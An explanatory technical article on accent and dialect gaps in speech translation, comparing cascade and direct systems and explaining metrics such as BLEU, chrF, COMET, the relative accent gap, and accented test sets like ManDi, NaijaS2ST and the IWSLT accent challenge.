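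A cascade relies on such repairs because it usually passes on one transcript and discards the other candidates. A system that considered every possible transcript t of the audio x would score a translation y as

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | t) × p(t | x), summed over all t

Suppose that in the sentence about the market the recogniser gives "ship" a probability of 0.55 and "sheep" 0.45. The translation model always translates "sheep" as "Schafe". It translates "ship" as "Schiff" with a probability of 0.8, but as "Schafe" with a probability of 0.2 because farmers are more likely to sell sheep than ships. Summed over both transcripts, the probability of "Schafe" is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.56, so a system that used this sum would choose the correct translation. An ordinary cascade passes on only "ship" and therefore chooses "Schiff".

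Developers have tried to recover some of this lost information. *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (Ahmad, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the entries to the yearly competition of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). A team from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used an LLM to produce the best transcript from several candidates. NetEase, a Chinese company, trained its translation model on automatic transcripts instead of human ones, which exposes the model to typical recognition errors. But the Karlsruhe team found that correcting the final translation with an LLM worked less well when recognition was poor. Correction may therefore help less with accents that recognisers handle poorly.

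A translation model can also make an error worse. When Papi and colleagues added noise to recordings, the recognisers in their cascades often produced text that nobody had spoken, and the LLMs translated that text without access to the audio.

### Translating without a transcript

A direct model can translate the sentence without first deciding between "ship" and "sheep". Its encoder turns the ambiguous vowel into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers and the rest of the sentence to choose between "Schiff" and "Schafe". A SpeechLLM can do the same, and can also use an LLM's much broader knowledge of what farmers sell. Some designs combine the approaches. For example, DeSTA2, a SpeechLLM built on Whisper and Llama 3, gives its LLM both the transcript and a representation of the audio.

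A direct model benefits from access to the audio only if its encoder preserves the relevant detail. If the encoder represents the speaker's vowel the same way as the vowel in "ship", the direct model has no more information about the word than a cascade does.

Direct models can also preserve the sound of a word they do not know. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) gives an example involving a rare name rather than an accent. For a German sentence about Mogadishu, a pipeline wrote the city's name as "UgoDIShu", and its speech synthesiser read parts of it as separate letters. A direct speech-to-speech model mostly copied the original pronunciation, which people could understand.

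Direct models still depend on scarce recordings paired with translations. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a direct model with a cascade built from matching parts. The direct model did better when both were trained on all the data, but not when both were trained on part of it.

For English to German, the most restricted category of IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026) allows seven collections of parallel text for training but only two that pair English speech with German translations. One, CoVoST 2, takes its recordings from the US-dominated Common Voice, and the other comes from European Parliament debates. Neither is likely to contain much Nigerian or Jamaican English.

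Developers can adapt a cascade to Nigerian English using only transcribed recordings, whereas a conventional direct model also requires translations of those recordings. Many SpeechLLMs are trained on transcribed recordings to connect speech with text. Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, for example, used about two million hours of speech recognition data for this step. Because the LLM can already translate, transcribed accented speech could improve such a model's translations too.

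### Why word error rate does not predict the damage

If a recogniser drops "not" from "the patient should not take the tablets with milk", the translation reverses the instruction. If it drops the second "the", a German translation will hardly change, and a Mandarin one may not change at all, since Mandarin has no articles. Both transcripts have one deletion in nine words, a WER of 11%.

Some differences from the reference transcript raise WER but are desirable in translation. The professional translators who prepared IWSLT's accented test set left out hesitations such as "hmm". A recogniser that also omits them suits translation better, even if its WER is higher.

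The two designs also tend to get different kinds of words wrong. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) analysed translations from English into four Nigerian languages. The cascade's errors were concentrated in numbers, symbols and punctuation, while a model that received the audio directly made errors more often in verbs, adverbs and other content words. Maltais and colleagues attribute the cascade's pattern to its intermediate transcript. An accent that makes "fifty" sound like "fifteen" could therefore be especially harmful in a cascade, even if the overall WER is low.

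### Scoring a translation

The oldest metric still in wide use is BLEU, which counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a human reference translation:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that match the reference, and BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference for the sentence about the market is "Der Bauer hat gestern seine Schafe auf dem Markt verkauft":

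| Translation | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Der Bauer hat gestern sein Schiff auf dem Markt verkauft | The farmer sold his ship | 52.5 |
| Gestern verkaufte der Landwirt seine Schafe auf dem Markt | The farmer sold his sheep | 39.9 |

The wrong translation scores higher because eight of its ten words match the reference, in the same order. The correct one differs from the reference in its word for "farmer", its past tense and its word order. These chance effects partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, so BLEU is more useful for a whole test set than for one sentence.

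The metric chrF compares character sequences, usually up to six characters long, in the output and the reference translation. It combines precision (how much of the output is in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference is in the output). It gives partial credit for near matches such as "sein" and "seine", which makes it better suited to languages whose words have many endings. A variant called chrF++ also compares single words and word pairs. Like BLEU, both metrics penalise correct paraphrases.

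COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. It estimates quality from numerical representations of the source text, the translation and the reference, so it can give similar scores to translations that use near-synonyms such as "Landwirt" and "Bauer". But it can miss obvious failures. Maltais and colleagues used a version of COMET for African languages to score SeamlessM4T's translations from English into Yorùbá. The average was a respectable 55.4, while chrF++ was only 14.2. The researchers read SeamlessM4T's output for Nigerian languages and found that much of it was still in English.

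Quality estimation uses a similar network but needs only the source text and the translation, not a reference. It suits accent research because most collections of accented speech have transcripts but no translations. The source text has to be a human transcript, because the recogniser's own transcript may contain errors. If the recogniser wrongly transcribed a word as "ship" and researchers used that transcript as the source, "Schiff" would count as a perfect translation and the score would not reflect the recognition error.

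Papi and colleagues use quality estimation versions of two learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, and give the worst possible score to any translation that a language detector flags as being in the wrong language. They checked the metrics against native speakers' ratings of three systems in eight language pairs, with 60 items per pair. Across all the ratings, the average correlation was 0.46 for xCOMET and 0.57 for MetricX. For rankings of the three systems' translations of the same sentence, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.13. Averages over a large accent group are therefore more trustworthy than scores for individual sentences. The check did not test whether the metrics are equally reliable across accents.

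The top-ranked system can also depend on the metric. In IWSLT's 2024 test on accented conversations, NetEase's system ranked first on BLEU and in human ratings, while one from Carnegie Mellon University ranked first on COMET. Human raters also scored translations of these conversations lower than those of talks, television series or workout videos, but COMET scores were lower for the workout videos than for the conversations.

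When a system's output is speech, researchers usually transcribe it with a recogniser before scoring it, which can introduce another accent gap. Maltais and colleagues used a synthesiser with a Nigerian accent to read out English translations from Yorùbá. The score was 58.6 with a general recogniser and 65.4 with one fine-tuned on their own Nigerian recordings. With a British voice, the two recognisers gave almost the same score. For the other three source languages, the choice of recogniser changed the scores for the Nigerian voice by about a point or less.

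### The relative accent gap and the spread across accents

Papi and colleagues define the relative accent gap as

Δ = 100 × (Q_standard − Q_other) / Q_standard

Q_standard is the quality score for the standard variety, and Q_other is the score for other varieties. Higher scores are better, unlike with WER. If a system scores 80 on standard speech and 60 on other varieties, the gap is 100 × 20/80 = 25%. A negative gap means the system does better on the other varieties. One of Maltais and colleagues' cascades scored 52.6 when translating British English into Hausa and 47.6 when translating Nigerian English into Hausa, a gap of 9.5%.

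Like the max/min ratio for WER, this gap depends on the scale. MetricX gives an error score from 0 (perfect) to 25, which Papi and colleagues convert to quality with the formula 100 − 4 × error. Errors of 5 and 10 become quality scores of 80 and 60, a relative gap of 25%, although the second error is twice the first.

As in recognition, a poor system can have a small gap because it translates every group's speech badly. OWSM, the public reconstruction of Whisper, had the smallest gap of 17 systems on ManDi, a set of Mandarin recordings, at 1.8% as measured by xCOMET. But on two other sets of Chinese speech, OWSM scored 26.0 and 30.4, while a cascade of Whisper and the LLM Aya scored 78.1 and 78.8.

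Changing the metric can change the gap just as much. OWSM's gap on ManDi was 31.6% with MetricX. The gap for the cascade of Whisper and Aya was 38.9% with xCOMET but 18.6% with MetricX, and the gap for Qwen3-Omni, a SpeechLLM, was 20.2% with xCOMET but −9.2% with MetricX. A ranking of systems by their ManDi gap is therefore not very reliable unless it holds with both metrics.

The relative gap requires a standard variety and combines all the others. Where a collection defines no standard, Papi and colleagues report the standard deviation of the scores across accents:

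σ = √[ (1/K) Σ (Q_k − Q_mean)² ]

K is the number of accents and Q_k is the score for accent k. If four accents score 84 and a fifth scores 64, the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 8.0. If the five scores are 88, 88, 80, 72 and 72, the mean is still 80 and the standard deviation is 7.2. The standard deviations are close, but in the first case one group gets much worse translations than all the others, so readers also need the individual scores.

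Some of the spread across accents is also due to chance. For English to German, Papi and colleagues found standard deviations across accents of 2.3 points for SeamlessM4T and 8.5 for DeSTA2, with at most 100 recordings per accent. If scores for individual sentences have a standard deviation of 20 points, each accent's average has a standard error of at least 2 points. Chance alone could then produce most of the spread for SeamlessM4T, but not most of the spread for DeSTA2.

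### Test sets for accents and dialects

Papi and colleagues compare varieties using two collections, CommonAccent and ManDi. IWSLT has an accent challenge, and Maltais and colleagues recorded English in two accents. *NADI 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic speech, tests systems on dialects.

| Test set | Speech | Translated into | Main difference tested | Reference translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
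| CommonAccent | Volunteers reading varied English, German, Spanish or Italian sentences | Seven languages from English, English from the rest | Accent | No |
| ManDi | Speakers reading the same texts in Standard Mandarin and their own dialect | English | Dialect | No |
| IWSLT accent challenge | Friends talking in English | German | Accent, in conversation | Yes |
| NaijaS2ST, English part | Sentences read in Nigerian and British accents | Four Nigerian languages | Accent | Yes |
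| NADI 2026 | Spontaneous speech in eight Arabic dialects | English | Dialect | Yes |

CommonAccent covers 4 to 16 varieties of each language. Its recordings are of sentences written for speakers of all varieties, so dialect words and grammar should have little effect, but speakers with different accents read different sentences.

ManDi contains 9.6 hours of speech from 36 people, covering six regional dialects as well as Standard Mandarin. Papi and colleagues use only the poem and short-passage recordings, not the single words. Each person reads the same material in their regional dialect and in Standard Mandarin, so differences in voice and subject cannot explain the gap. The shared texts also limit differences in vocabulary, so the test mostly measures the effect of dialect differences in pronunciation, including tone. Speakers from Taiyuan, whose dialect has merged tones that Standard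 Mandarin keeps apart, had the lowest scores. The test includes few different sentences because speakers repeat the same texts.

The IWSLT accent challenge consists of 1,448 utterances from 76 EdAcc conversations, about 3.5 hours of audio. Professional translators translated the transcripts and could listen to the recordings. The organisers' short description, *CHALLENGEACCENT*, describes spontaneous speech as a major difficulty alongside accent.

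Ahmad and colleagues sorted the speakers into 33 accents, mostly by country, using the speakers' own descriptions where possible and otherwise details such as first language. That leaves an average of about six minutes of speech per accent, and the North Macedonian and Pakistani groups have less than one minute each. All the systems scored below 10 BLEU on Brazilian, German, Mexican and South African speakers, compared with an average of 18.7 across accents. Small samples and difficult content, such as names of food ingredients, may partly explain the low scores.

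Scoring can also distort the measured gap between accent groups. Competitors translate whole recordings, and a program then divides their output to match the reference sentences. If the program puts a word in the wrong sentence, both sentences can lose points, and short sentences lose the most. An accent group whose speakers happened to give short answers could therefore score lower for equally good translations.

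IWSLT still used the accent challenge for English to German in 2026 and ranked systems by COMET score. That year's competition also included call-centre conversations, for which Beck and colleagues had about five hours of their customer-service calls translated into languages including German, Chinese and Japanese.

### What a matched comparison would require

To attribute a gap in translation quality to accent, researchers would need many speakers of each accent to say the same sentences, with similar equipment and fluency. They would also need to score all the translations against the same transcripts and references.

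Maltais and colleagues nearly isolate the effect of accent by having British and Nigerian speakers read the same English test sentences. But only four British people took part, and they used laptops with good microphones while the Nigerians used a mobile app, so part of any difference between the groups could come from the equipment or from those four voices. ManDi avoids this problem by recording each person in two varieties, but this is hard to do for English because few people can speak naturally in two accents of it.

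Where the wording differs between groups, as in the IWSLT accent challenge, researchers can still separate the effect of recognition errors from that of harder content in a cascade by running the translation model on both the human transcripts and the recogniser's output. Suppose accent A scores 85 with human transcripts and 80 with automatic ones, and accent B scores 78 and 65. The gap between the accents is 7 points with human transcripts and 15 with automatic ones. Recognition errors account for the additional 8 points, because they lower accent B's score by 13 points and accent A's by only 5.
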